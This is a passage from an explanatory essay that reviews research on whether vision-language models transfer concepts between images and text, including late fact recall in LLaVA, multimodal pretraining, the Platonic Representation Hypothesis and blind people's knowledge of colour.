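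Xu and colleagues then mislabeled the photographs. In one version they shuffled labels only among similar things, so that "crow" might go with photographs of penguins. In another they shuffled labels across all categories, so that "crow" might go with photographs of kayaks.

| Labels during training | Score of the 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Shuffled among similar things | 79.8 |
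| Shuffled across all categories | 50.0 |

Shuffling across categories reduced the score to about the level of guessing. If the language model had applied a rule that anything labelled "crow" is a bird, it should have called the kayaks birds, and neither kind of shuffling should have mattered. A likely reason for the drop is that photographs of birds have similar vectors in the encoder, and the names of birds have similar vectors in the language model, so the projector can learn to map one group to the other. It cannot do this when the photographs labelled as birds show kayaks and hummus. Consistent with this explanation, models did better on categories whose members look alike. How accurate the language model was on a category when tested in text made no detectable difference.

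Xu and colleagues also tried to test whether the photographs in a category have to match its meaning or only look alike. They swapped labels between whole categories, so that photographs of birds, for example, all carried the names of school supplies. The model scored 51.5 with swapped labels and 57.5 with correct labels on the same reduced dataset. Random answers would score about 50, so the model that learned the swapped labels did hardly better than guessing. The researchers count both scores as above chance because they use a lower baseline, the 34.7 that comes from always giving the more common answer. The difference between the two scores was also not statistically significant (p = 0.19), so the experiment can't settle the question.

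The main test was also fairly easy. The researchers drew the wrong categories at random, so a question about a picture of a crow would more often mention furniture or tools than mammals. A rough idea of what the picture showed would often be enough to answer, and BEIT's results suggest that encoders trained only on images pass on rough information best. Xu and colleagues also wanted to test spatial relations, such as whether a model taught "below" would understand "above", but their models could not learn the basic task.

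None of this is immediate transfer, because the projector learned from thousands of labelled pictures. A newly sighted woman might similarly learn to recognise crows, parrots and eagles from a friend who points at each and names it. If she then sees a parrot and says it is a bird, she is combining the name she was taught with her earlier knowledge that parrots are birds. Molyneux's man gets no such lessons. An untrained projector would give the language model meaningless numbers, so two networks joined in this way could not pass his test at first sight.

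### Recognising a glacier but forgetting where it is

Models are much worse at using particular facts. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) tested seven vision-language models, including versions of LLaVA and OpenAI's GPT-4V. They asked each question twice, once naming the thing in the text and once only showing a picture of it.

A model might fail a question about a picture because it cannot identify what the picture shows, or because it lacks the information needed to answer. To rule out both, Ashok and colleagues kept only questions where the model could identify the thing in the picture and answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They dropped questions that the model could answer from an uninformative image, such as random pixels, since those answers could be guesses. On the remaining questions, the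 models were right 84.70% of the time when the text named the thing and 42.05% when they had only the picture.

The models answered simple sums correctly 98.66% of the time when both numbers were in the text, as in 5 + 17. When one number was a handwritten digit in a picture, they were right only 31.28% of the time, although they had already identified the digit correctly.

The selection of questions probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Ashok and colleagues kept questions that a model had just answered correctly with the name present, so some lucky answers counted in favour of text. But luck could hardly explain a gap of 67 percentage points on simple sums.

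Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Too Late to Recall*. To say which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in from a photograph, a model must first identify the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. They argue that LLaVA-style models finish identifying what an image shows too late to recall facts about it properly.

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which passes its results up to the next. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the input, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position. When the glacier's name is in the text, recall works roughly as follows:

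1. In the early layers, the feed-forward parts add facts about the glacier at the positions where its name appears.
2. In the middle and late layers, the model brings the relevant fact to the last position, where it produces the answer.

With a photograph, a LLaVA model goes through different steps:

1. The projector supplies vectors that look nothing like those for words. The average cosine between the two kinds, ignoring sign, is only 0.06 to 0.08, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. The early feed-forward parts therefore do not respond as they would to the glacier's name.
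2. The model works out what the photograph shows only in the middle to late layers.
3. By then the information has already passed the layers that add facts, and it cannot go back down.

To check this account, Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the input and estimated which parts of the network mattered for the answer. With text, the early layers at the name and the later layers at the last position both mattered. With images, only the later layers mattered in the LLaVA models, while both mattered in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. They also trained simple classifiers to identify, from each layer, which of 50 kinds of thing an image showed. In the LLaVA models, the classifiers did poorly on the early layers and improved sharply in the middle to late ones, while in Gemma and Qwen they did well on every layer.

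In the most direct test, the researchers supplied the missing information by copying the output of the early feed-forward layers from the original language model into the LLaVA model. For each of three LLaVA models, they used 100 questions that the language model answered correctly from the name but the LLaVA model answered wrongly from the picture. Copying the output corrected an average of 35% of the wrong answers, compared with 16% when they copied it to a random position. The comparison is somewhat generous, because the researchers chose the position by calculating where the copy would push the model towards the language model's answer, and they reported the range of layers that worked best. About two-thirds of the errors remained, so late recognition is probably only part of the explanation.

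### Which models have this problem

Venhoff and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,000 questions each, counting only pictures that the model had identified correctly. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Correct from the name | Correct from the picture | Correct from the picture, after reasoning in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 37% |
| Pixtral-Large (124B) | 68% | 56% | 71% |
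| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49% | 53% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse from pictures, but some of the losses were only two or three points, which could be due to chance in a test of 1,000 questions. The clear losses were in the four LLaVA models, the two Pixtral models and Llama 3.2 Vision.

Size does not seem to be what matters most. Pixtral-Large lost 12 points, while the much smaller Gemma 3 12B, which trained on text and images together, lost none. A projector does not make the problem unavoidable either. Qwen2.5-VL has one, but it went through more than 4 trillion tokens of multimodal training. (A token is a piece of text or image that a model processes as one unit.)

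Most models improved when they described the picture and identified its subject in words before answering. This fits the proposed mechanism, because once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name passes through the early layers like any other text. Pixtral-Large and GPT-4o did about as well this way as when they were given the name. The smallest LLaVA model did not improve, and Venhoff and colleagues noted that its answers became less orderly. Many newer models reason in words before they answer, so they may have this problem less often.

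Putting a picture into words can also lose information. In *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (2024), Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the tags that people had attached to photographs online, with the answer removed. GPT-4 chose the right category out of 86 for 69.84% of the photographs, while GPT-4V, which was given the photographs, was right for 90.1%. Some tags, such as "25+faves", contained no useful information, so better descriptions would probably have narrowed the gap.

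### How training on text affects vision

The experiments described so far started with networks that were already trained. A team at Meta instead trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text and images, and published the results in August 2026 as *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*. In one experiment, every model received 50 billion tokens of image data and between zero and 200 billion tokens of ordinary text. The more text a model received, the better it was at drawing and at answering questions about images, especially questions that required general knowledge or reading text and charts.

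The added text made training longer overall, and a model that reads better will understand questions about images better. A larger comparison avoids the first problem by training two models, each with 13.5 billion parameters, on the same amount of data, 2 trillion tokens. In both, a quarter of the training taught the model to describe images. For the second model, the researchers replaced most of the drawing examples with ordinary text, which raised the share of text from 50% to 70%. The second model averaged 43.1% on visual questions, compared with 41.4% for the first, and its drawings matched their prompts slightly better, though it trained on only a fifth as many drawing examples.

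But a model's visual score can improve without knowledge carrying over from text. In another of the team's experiments, text in which every "word" was one letter repeated a few times improved image generation more than real text from the web did, though it contained nothing about what things look like. Similarly, training on images of a single plain colour made models better at predicting text, while training on natural photographs made them slightly worse. The researchers suggest that learning two modalities together helps in itself, but that when the data in both is complex, the modalities compete for the network's limited capacity.

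The team's tests with computer-generated scenes, described earlier, are better evidence about particular concepts, and they showed that some transfer while others do not. Colours and shapes did not transfer directly, but drawing them helped models later learn to answer questions about them. During this retraining, the accuracy of models that had drawn a colour or shape averaged 13 to 27 points higher than that of models that had never encountered it. Answering questions about a colour did not help models learn to draw it, and answering questions about a shape helped only a little. Both tasks involve images, so the results are weaker evidence about knowledge that comes from text alone.

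Adding images did not help with language in general. When the team kept text at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images, scores on language tests fell slightly. The researchers thought this was mainly because captions are written differently from ordinary text. Adding drawing examples made no consistent difference.

### Adding images late

The Meta team also varied when models first received images. Models that trained on text alone for longer did worse on most visual tasks. But every model trained on 1 trillion tokens in total, so those that started on images later also received less image data. The model that started last received about 100 billion tokens of image data, compared with 500 billion for the one that had images from the start.

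When models received equal amounts of image data, timing mattered much less. Of two 13.5-billion-parameter models, one received images throughout its training and the other only in the last 40%. The early model averaged 41.4% on visual questions and the late one 40.7%, though the late one did slightly better at reading text and charts. Brown and colleagues also kept the number of image–text examples the same and found that an early start helped, so starting early probably does help, but the benefit may be small.

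The Meta team trained five models on between zero and 800 billion tokens of text, then gave them all identical training on text and images, to see how introducing images later changes a model internally. The more text a model had started with, the weaker the signals in the part of the network that handles images, and the less attention it paid to the picture when producing text. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and conclude that these models rely more on expectations learned from text. That would explain some visual mistakes, such as saying that a three-legged dog has four legs. However, weaker signals are only indirect evidence that a model's answers ignore the picture.

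Training the models on images first did not help, although babies see long before they talk. The team trained models on text, image description and drawing in separate stages and tried all six orders. None did as well on visual tasks as mixing the three together, even when the team repeated some of the earlier material to reduce forgetting.

### Whether images improve spatial reasoning in text

An average over many language tests could hide an improvement in one ability. Wu, Wu and colleagues (July 2026) report in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* that training on images improved spatial reasoning about mazes and maps, even though the questions were entirely in text. They trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text, with or without added image–text data. The improvement was small in the smallest models and grew with model size. Overall performance on language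 tests stayed about the same.

The largest models used about 3 billion parameters at a time. Their scores moved up and down considerably during training, so an average over the last four saved versions is a useful check on the final score:

| Image–text data added (tokens) | Final spatial score | Average of last four versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 38.1% |
| 25 billion | 39.3% | 39.3% |
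| 50 billion | 38.0% | 36.6% |
| 75 billion | 41.4% | 42.1% |

The model with the most image data scored highest on both measures, with a lead of about four points in the average score. But the model with 50 billion added tokens had a lower average than the one with no images, which is hard to explain if images steadily improve spatial reasoning. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because there was only one large model for each amount of data.

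The added data also included text, from captions and from web documents that mix pictures with writing. People often describe where things are when they write text to go with a picture, so the words alone may have taught the models something about space. Training another model on the same captions and documents with the pictures removed would show how much the images contributed.

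## Whether similar internal structure amounts to a shared concept

Researchers compare the vectors that networks compute for pictures with those they compute for text. They often find that the two sets are organised similarly, even when they come from networks trained separately. Some take this as a sign that pictures and text lead to the same concepts, but similar organisation is only one sense in which concepts can be "shared".

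Suppose two librarians who have never met both put cookery next to gardening and far from law. Their libraries have a similar structure, but a shelf number from one won't locate the same book in the other. If both adopted the same numbering, they would have a common code. Transfer occurs when a reader can use a book's location in one library to find it in the other. She can do this without a common code if someone gives her a conversion table.

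A projector is a conversion table of this kind, and it lets a language model use pictures even though the image encoder has its own code. A common code does not guarantee transfer. For example, a LLaVA model may identify a glacier in a photograph in a form its language model can use, but too late in its processing to recall which country the glacier is in.

Two representations can also have similar structure because of the things they represent. In *Relative Drawing Identification Complexity is Invariant to Modality in Vision-Language Models*, Freitas, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025) gave models such as GPT-4o simple drawings of 20 things, either as images or as typed coordinates for each line. For each one, they looked for the drawing with the fewest straight lines that a model could still identify reliably. Models generally needed fewer lines with images, but the order of difficulty was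 similar in both formats. The models may connect the two formats closely, or some things, such as a house, may just be simpler to draw than others, such as a cat.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about similar structure. It proposes that as networks improve, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name compares pictures and sentences to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all that the prisoners there see of real objects.

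To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia, 1,024 of them in the main test:

1. For each picture, find the ten other pictures with the most similar vectors in the vision model.
2. For its caption, find the ten other captions with the most similar vectors in the language model.
3. Count how many of the ten neighbours are the same items in both lists, and divide by ten.
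4. Average this over all the pictures.

A score of 1 means that every list matches, and the score expected by chance is about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

They also offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by working out which things occur together. In an idealised case, the similarity between the network's vectors for a and b comes to equal, up to a constant,

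log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

If surfboards appear in 1% of scenes, waves in 2% and both in 0.5%, they appear together 0.005 ÷ (0.01 × 0.02) = 25 times as often as they would by chance. If every scene produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and neither leaves anything out, this ratio is the same in the pictures as in the sentences. A network trained on the pictures and one trained on the sentences should then learn the same similarities.

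Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, that no picture can express a belief in freedom of speech, and that touch could convey an object's shape but not its colour. They suggest that the information two modalities share limits how far their representations can converge. In their test, more detailed captions made the representations of vision and language models more similar.

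### Later tests of the hypothesis

Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise when vectors have more dimensions, even if the vectors are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours models with more layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

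The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. More capable language models shared more nearest neighbours with vision models, but the distances between neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues describe this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

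*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement between models extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links, then checked which links two models had in common. The overlap generally grew with model size, but it was much weaker when the links also had to have similar lengths. The models seem to agree more on which things go together than on how far apart they are.

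A more serious criticism is that 1,024 pictures are too few. In so small a collection, there may be only one other car to match with a photograph of a car, so it becomes the nearest neighbour in both models. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car seen from the same angle, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the vision model DINOv2 and a small language model. The score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, which is still far above chance but means that fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched. Pairs of models working in the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

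When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The comparison with same-modality pairs is a little unfair, because two vision models receive the same picture, while a language model receives only a caption. Longer captions helped, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

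Their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, fit the conclusion less neatly. The measure of agreement here was the correlation between distances separating items in one model and distances separating the same items in another. For distances between classes, the correlation between text and image models was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. For distances within a class, it was 77–85% of the correlation between vision models. By this measure, agreement between text and image models fell short of agreement between vision models by about the same proportion for broad categories as for details.

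The 2024 prediction that language models would keep becoming more similar to vision models as they improved has also held up poorly. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that similarity to vision models levelled off among recent ones when they measured ability by reasoning and knowledge tests, but continued to rise somewhat when they used tests closer to predicting text.

Similar internal structure may not come from learning. In a comparison of language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.864 before training and 0.612 after it. The similarity before training was presumably high because untrained models with the same design process their input alike. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that, without a criterion for what a representation is about, similar patterns may reflect accidental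 correlations. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that extra text helped with visual tasks and took this as support for the hypothesis of a shared model of reality. But text made of repeated letters also improved image generation, so the benefit is weak evidence for that hypothesis.

### Matching by structure alone

Even without a common code, similar structure could in principle show which item in one modality corresponds to which in the other. Imagine a newly sighted woman who knows a ball, an egg, a brick and a spiky star by touch. She can say how different each pair feels, and how different any two objects in front of her look, but she does not know which seen object is which. She could try every pairing of felt objects with seen ones and choose the pairing that minimises

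the sum, over all pairs of objects, of (felt difference − seen difference)²

With four objects there are 24 pairings. Take some invented figures, in which the objects feel as if they lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a scale from smooth to spiky, and look as if they lie at 0, 1, 3 and 8. The correct pairing gives:

| Pair | Felt difference | Seen difference | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and egg | 1 | 1 | 0 |
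| Ball and brick | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ball and star | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Egg and brick | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Egg and star | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Brick and star | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The correct pairing gives a total of 3. Swapping the ball and the egg gives 7, the next lowest total, and reversing the whole order gives 51. The method works here because the objects are unevenly spaced. If they were at 0, 1, 2 and 3 in both senses, the reversed order would fit just as well as the correct one.

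The method fails with only a globe and a cube, because there is only one difference to compare, and it stays the same if she swaps them. If they feel 5 units apart and look 5 units apart, both pairings give (5 − 5)² = 0.

Leibniz's answer to Molyneux therefore depends on the structure within each object. Only the cube has corners, so the cube and the globe are not interchangeable. The man must still be able to recognize a corner by sight, or at least see that some points differ from their surroundings. The chicks tested at first sight also had only two objects to choose between, a smooth cube and a bumpy one. They could not have worked out which was which by comparing the difference between the cubes in each sense, so they must have used some property of each cube.

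On what Clarke calls the standard reading of Molyneux's question, the newly sighted person must answer without inference, so similar structure would not be enough by itself. Schwenkler (2015), commenting on Altieri's article *Multimodal Theories of Recognition and Their Relation to Molyneux's Question*, accepts its argument that a theory of inborn concepts predicts a "yes" only if sensory representations are also cross-modal from birth or translate automatically into a common code.

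### Matching pictures to words without paired data

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, applied the same method to networks. They averaged the image vectors for each category, such as cats or aeroplanes, and the text vectors for its name. They then looked for the pairing of images with names that minimised the squared differences between the distances separating the image vectors and those separating the matching text vectors, without telling the program which name belonged to which images.

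Ten categories can be paired with ten names in 3,628,800 ways, few enough for a computer to find the best pairing. With DINOv2, which learned from images alone, the best pairing matched eight of the ten categories in the CIFAR-10 collection to their correct names, and all ten in another collection with the same categories. A random pairing would get one right on average. Pairing randomly within the animals and within the vehicles would get two right on average, so the match must have used finer differences than the one between animals and vehicles.

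These were the best results from many combinations of models. In another comparison, DINOv2 averaged 69.5% on CIFAR-10, with a spread of 24 points between runs. Accuracy also depended on the search method. Two standard methods that settled on clearly worse pairings named only 33.5% and 38% of the categories correctly, while one that found the best pairing nine times in ten named 94% correctly.

The results for larger sets are harder to interpret. Schnaus and colleagues found accurate matches for some sets of up to about 40 categories, but they had used the correct pairing to select categories whose distances agreed well. This shows that such sets exist, but someone without the answers would not know which categories to choose. Their most realistic test used no labels on the pictures. A program sorted the CIFAR-10 pictures into groups by similarity and matched the groups to the ten names.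 At best, it gave 51.1% of the pictures the right name, compared with 10% by chance.

Held and colleagues found that newly sighted patients improved within days at connecting sight with touch, but left open whether the patients needed to see and touch things together or whether separate, uncorrelated experience in each sense would have been enough. Huh and colleagues cite the improvement as support for their hypothesis, which implies that newly sighted people would fail at first but could easily connect the two senses after some visual experience. However, the patients had been looking at things while holding them, so they had the human equivalent of paired data.

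Schnaus's results show that separate experience can contain enough information to link two modalities, at least for a few distinct categories, but not that a brain could find the link. To test this, researchers could let patients see objects only behind glass and handle other objects only out of sight for several days. If touch-to-sight matching improved anyway, paired experience would not be necessary. But patients would have to avoid seeing their own hands touch anything, which would be hard to arrange after eye surgery.

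### Whether one model uses a common code

A model that handles both text and images could represent them in a shared space or in separate ones. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) argues that a model's middle layers contain a shared space, where representations of inputs with similar meanings lie close together whatever their language or modality. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain has a central hub for meaning, connected to separate regions for each sense.

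Researchers can examine a middle layer by converting its vectors into the words they are closest to producing. In models trained mainly on English, this gives meaningful English words even when the input is in another language. LLaVA gave similar results with pictures, as did SALMONN with sound. Researchers could also steer a model's output by using English words to change its middle-layer vectors, even when the input was not English text. The steering result is better evidence for a common code than similarity alone, because it shows that the model uses the shared part.

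Training rewards LLaVA's projector for putting pictures into a code the language model can use, so it is not surprising that they end up in one. The semantic hub may simply be the language model's own code, which pictures reach through a learned mapping. If pictures reach it as late as Venhoff and colleagues found, a model could have a semantic hub and still show a transfer gap for facts.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found much more separation. They studied four models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, that place text and images in a joint space. For each model, they trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite every vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from thousands. Researchers often call these directions concepts, because many correspond to something recognisable,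 such as "red" or "two women". For each one they calculated

modality score = average strength for images ÷ (average strength for images + average strength for text)

A concept that is equally active for text and images scores 0.5. Almost all the activity belonged to concepts that scored near 0 or 1, meaning they responded to text or to images but hardly ever to both. Some of these concepts were still linked across text and images. For example, an image concept for surfboards pointed in a similar direction to several text concepts, and the image and text concepts tended to be active for matching pictures and captions.

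The method may exaggerate the separation. A sparse autoencoder keeps only the strongest concepts for each input, so if pictures consistently activate a concept slightly more than captions do, it may register only for pictures. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the directions for many of their one-modality concepts were poor at distinguishing pictures from text. The vectors may therefore have more in common than the scores indicate. A mixture of shared and separate processing would also fit the Meta team's finding that models trained best when text and images shared each layer's attention parts but had separate feed-forward parts.

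Models can also respond differently to the same words depending on whether the words are given as text or as an image. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave each of 13 models a passage that contradicted its earlier answer, either as typed text or as a picture of that text, and checked whether the model's new answer followed the passage.

The passage's format, picture or typed text, made little difference for most of the models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, followed the passage 2.5 times as often when it was a picture in one dataset, and about 1.6 times as often in the other. A small LLaVA model followed typed passages about twice as often in the second dataset. GPT-4o followed pictures more often in one dataset and typed text more often in the other. A large ratio can come from a small difference if a model seldom follows the passage in either form.

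The differences were larger when Lee and colleagues gave the models a typed passage and a pictured one that supported different answers. In one dataset, eight of the 13 models switched their preferred format when the order changed, and seven of those eight favoured whichever passage came last. Models might also favour the last of two typed passages, so the test with a single passage is better evidence about modality.

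Poor reading cannot explain why Claude followed passages shown as pictures more often, since misreading a passage would make a model less likely to repeat its answer. But the result does not rule out a shared representation of meaning. A model could represent a passage's meaning in the same way whether it appears as text or in a picture, and also keep track of the format. Similarly, a person may understand a rumour and a printed notice equally well but believe only the notice.

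## What can be learned about sensory concepts from language alone

People who are born blind and remain blind know a good deal about sight and colour, and much of it must come from what sighted people say. This makes them a natural comparison for language models trained only on text. But blind people also have touch, hearing, a body and feelings, which these models lack, and the models learn from far more text than anyone could read. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read.

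### What "look" and "see" mean to a blind child

In *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, Landau and Gleitman (1984) followed three blind children from about 18 months to five years of age. They tested one girl at age three on words for seeing and compared her with four blindfolded sighted children of the same age.

When told to "touch" a table, a blind girl and four blindfolded sighted children all tapped or banged it. When told to "look at" it, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it, while the blind girl kept her head still and ran her hands over it. When told to touch the table but not look at it, she banged it, and when told that she could now look, she felt all its surfaces. Landau and Gleitman conclude that "look" meant the same to all five children, which was to explore something with the sense they mainly used to find out about objects.

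The girl also knew that other people's seeing works differently. She put an object in her mother's hand to let her mother touch it, but usually held it up at a distance to let her mother see it. She turned round to show the back of her trousers, and hid things by putting her body in the way. Her case shows that a child can understand this without sight, but one child cannot show how common this understanding is.

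To find out how she had learned it, the researchers studied 15 hours of video of her mother talking to her. The mother often said "look" and "see" when an object was within the girl's reach, but she used almost every other common verb then too. The grammar was more informative, because "look" and "see" were the only common verbs that came before whole clauses, as in "Let's see if Granny's home". A text-only model could also pick up that clue, but it can't reach for objects or explore them by touch.

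### What blind people know about colour

Blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue, but many don't know the colours of particular animals. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with 20 sighted people of similar age and education. Each participant sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour.

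The researchers also measured how easily sighted people could put each property into words. They asked them to describe their piles and calculated, for each animal, the chance that two words picked at random from the descriptions would be the same. For example, if people used ten words for an elephant's pile, eight of them "grey" and two "brown", the score would be

(8 × 7 + 2 × 1) ÷ (10 × 9) ≈ 0.64

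| Property | Ease of description | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Average sighted person's correlation with sighted group | Average blind person's correlation with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Blind and sighted people agreed less about animals' colour than about other aspects of their appearance, even though colour is the easiest to describe. This suggests that blind people did not learn what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions.

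Kim and colleagues think that blind people instead work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, and 30% said that elephants do, which is a sensible guess about a mammal. They were also more likely than sighted people to say, correctly, that sharks have scales. Most sighted people said skin, because a shark's scales are too fine to see easily. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. This kind of reasoning is little help with colour, because different kinds of animal can be the same colour, as polar bears, swans and sheep are.

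The case against learning from descriptions has a gap, because people may not often mention a property even when it is easy to describe. For example, sighted people rarely tell each other that crows are black. Kim and colleagues considered this possibility but knew of no evidence for it. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) has since provided a hint of such evidence, reporting that smaller language models sometimes get an object's colour wrong because text mentions unusual colours, such as green for a banana, more often than usual ones.

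Blind people do much better when they can reason about colour. In 2021 Kim, Bedny and colleagues asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults how likely it was that two things of the same kind would have the same colour. The National Eye Institute (2021) reports that blind people understood that two bananas are likely to match, and why, even though they had never seen that bananas are yellow. Both groups judged that two stop signs are more likely to match than two cars. With real objects, blind participants judged the difference between natural things and ordinary manufactured ones to be somewhat smaller than sighted participants did, but the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.86) on objects invented for the study, which nobody could have seen.

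The blind participants understood colour well enough to make inferences about it, including for objects that were new to them. Locke thought a blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow but take "yellow" to mean a texture. The results are evidence against this, but they don't address what it is like to see yellow.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not rely on colour when sorting the foods into groups. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age, like sighted people, think of red as heavier than yellow, though the association is weaker in blind people.

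### Guessing how many colours an object has

In Hauptman's study, 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 estimated how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours helps one object (such as a book of fairy tales) serve its purpose, but not the other (such as an instruction manual).

Blind and sighted people both estimated more colours for objects that benefit from colour, and the increase was about the same in both groups. Their estimates correlated strongly with other people's ratings of how useful colour is to each object (0.82 for blind people and 0.84 for sighted people). Asked to explain an answer about fairy-tale books, one blind participant said colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant said "the ones we own are colorful".

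GPT-4 also estimated more colours for objects that benefit from having more. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of individual blind people, and the same with those of individual sighted people. By comparison, the average correlation with the estimates of a sighted reference group was 0.59 for blind people and 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4 made some odd errors, such as estimating far more colours for scrapbook tape than people did.

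Hauptman and colleagues also looked at the difference in colours within each pair. GPT-4's differences correlated with blind people's (0.60) but not significantly with sighted people's (0.23), and blind people's correlated with sighted people's at 0.51. They infer that GPT-4 and blind people learn about colourfulness in partly different ways. But with only 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.23 correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.55, so GPT-4 may agree with sighted people as closely as blind people do.

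It is also unclear whether GPT-4 learned from text alone. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues list GPT-4 among the models also trained on images. A version that accepts only text input could still have been trained on images. GPT-4's result is therefore weaker evidence about language alone than the results from blind participants, even though those participants could also learn from touch and hearing.

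### Where the brain holds colour knowledge

Sighted people seem to hold knowledge of colour in two forms, and people born blind in only one. Wang, Bi and colleagues published the main evidence in 2020. *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind* (Lu, Wang and Bi, 2023) summarises their group's earlier work. The dorsal anterior temporal lobe, towards the front of the brain's side, represents the colours of objects in both sighted people and people born blind, according to this summary, while the posterior fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain towards the back, does so only in sighted people. Bi's review *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* (2021) interprets the first representation as knowledge derived from language and the second as knowledge derived from the senses.

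An earlier study gave a similar result. BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who’ve never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019) reports that 12 people blind from birth represented "red" in the same brain region as abstract concepts such as "justice", while 14 sighted people used different regions for the two. Alfonso Caramazza, the study's senior author, said that blind people know what red means "in the same way that you know what justice means".

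Blind and sighted people share a brain region that represents colour knowledge. This suggests that sighted people also hold colour knowledge in a form that does not depend on seeing, and that this form is not a substitute used only by blind people. But brain imaging cannot show that the knowledge came from language. Researchers infer that from blind people's lack of visual experience, and blind people can also learn about objects by handling them and reasoning about them.

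The scans also don't show what blind people are missing, because the extra region in sighted people might help them recognise colours, imagine them or do something else. A difference in location does not necessarily affect reasoning, just as unusual brain responses did not stop the cataract patients from combining sights and sounds.

### How language models rate words

Text contains some of the structure of perceived colour. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that the vectors language models such as BERT compute for colour words partly matched a standard map that places colours closer together the more alike they look to people. BERT dates from 2018, and today's models are far more capable. More recent work has covered many more words and all the senses.

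Xu and colleagues had four models rate about 4,400 English words and compared their ratings with people's. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had been trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on text and images. In the human data, 829 people had rated words for general qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. Another 3,500 had rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The senses included interoception, the perception of the body's internal state, such as hunger.

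When asked about senses and actions, the models kept replying that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The ratings measure the information the models have about people's experience, so they are evidence only about inferential understanding.

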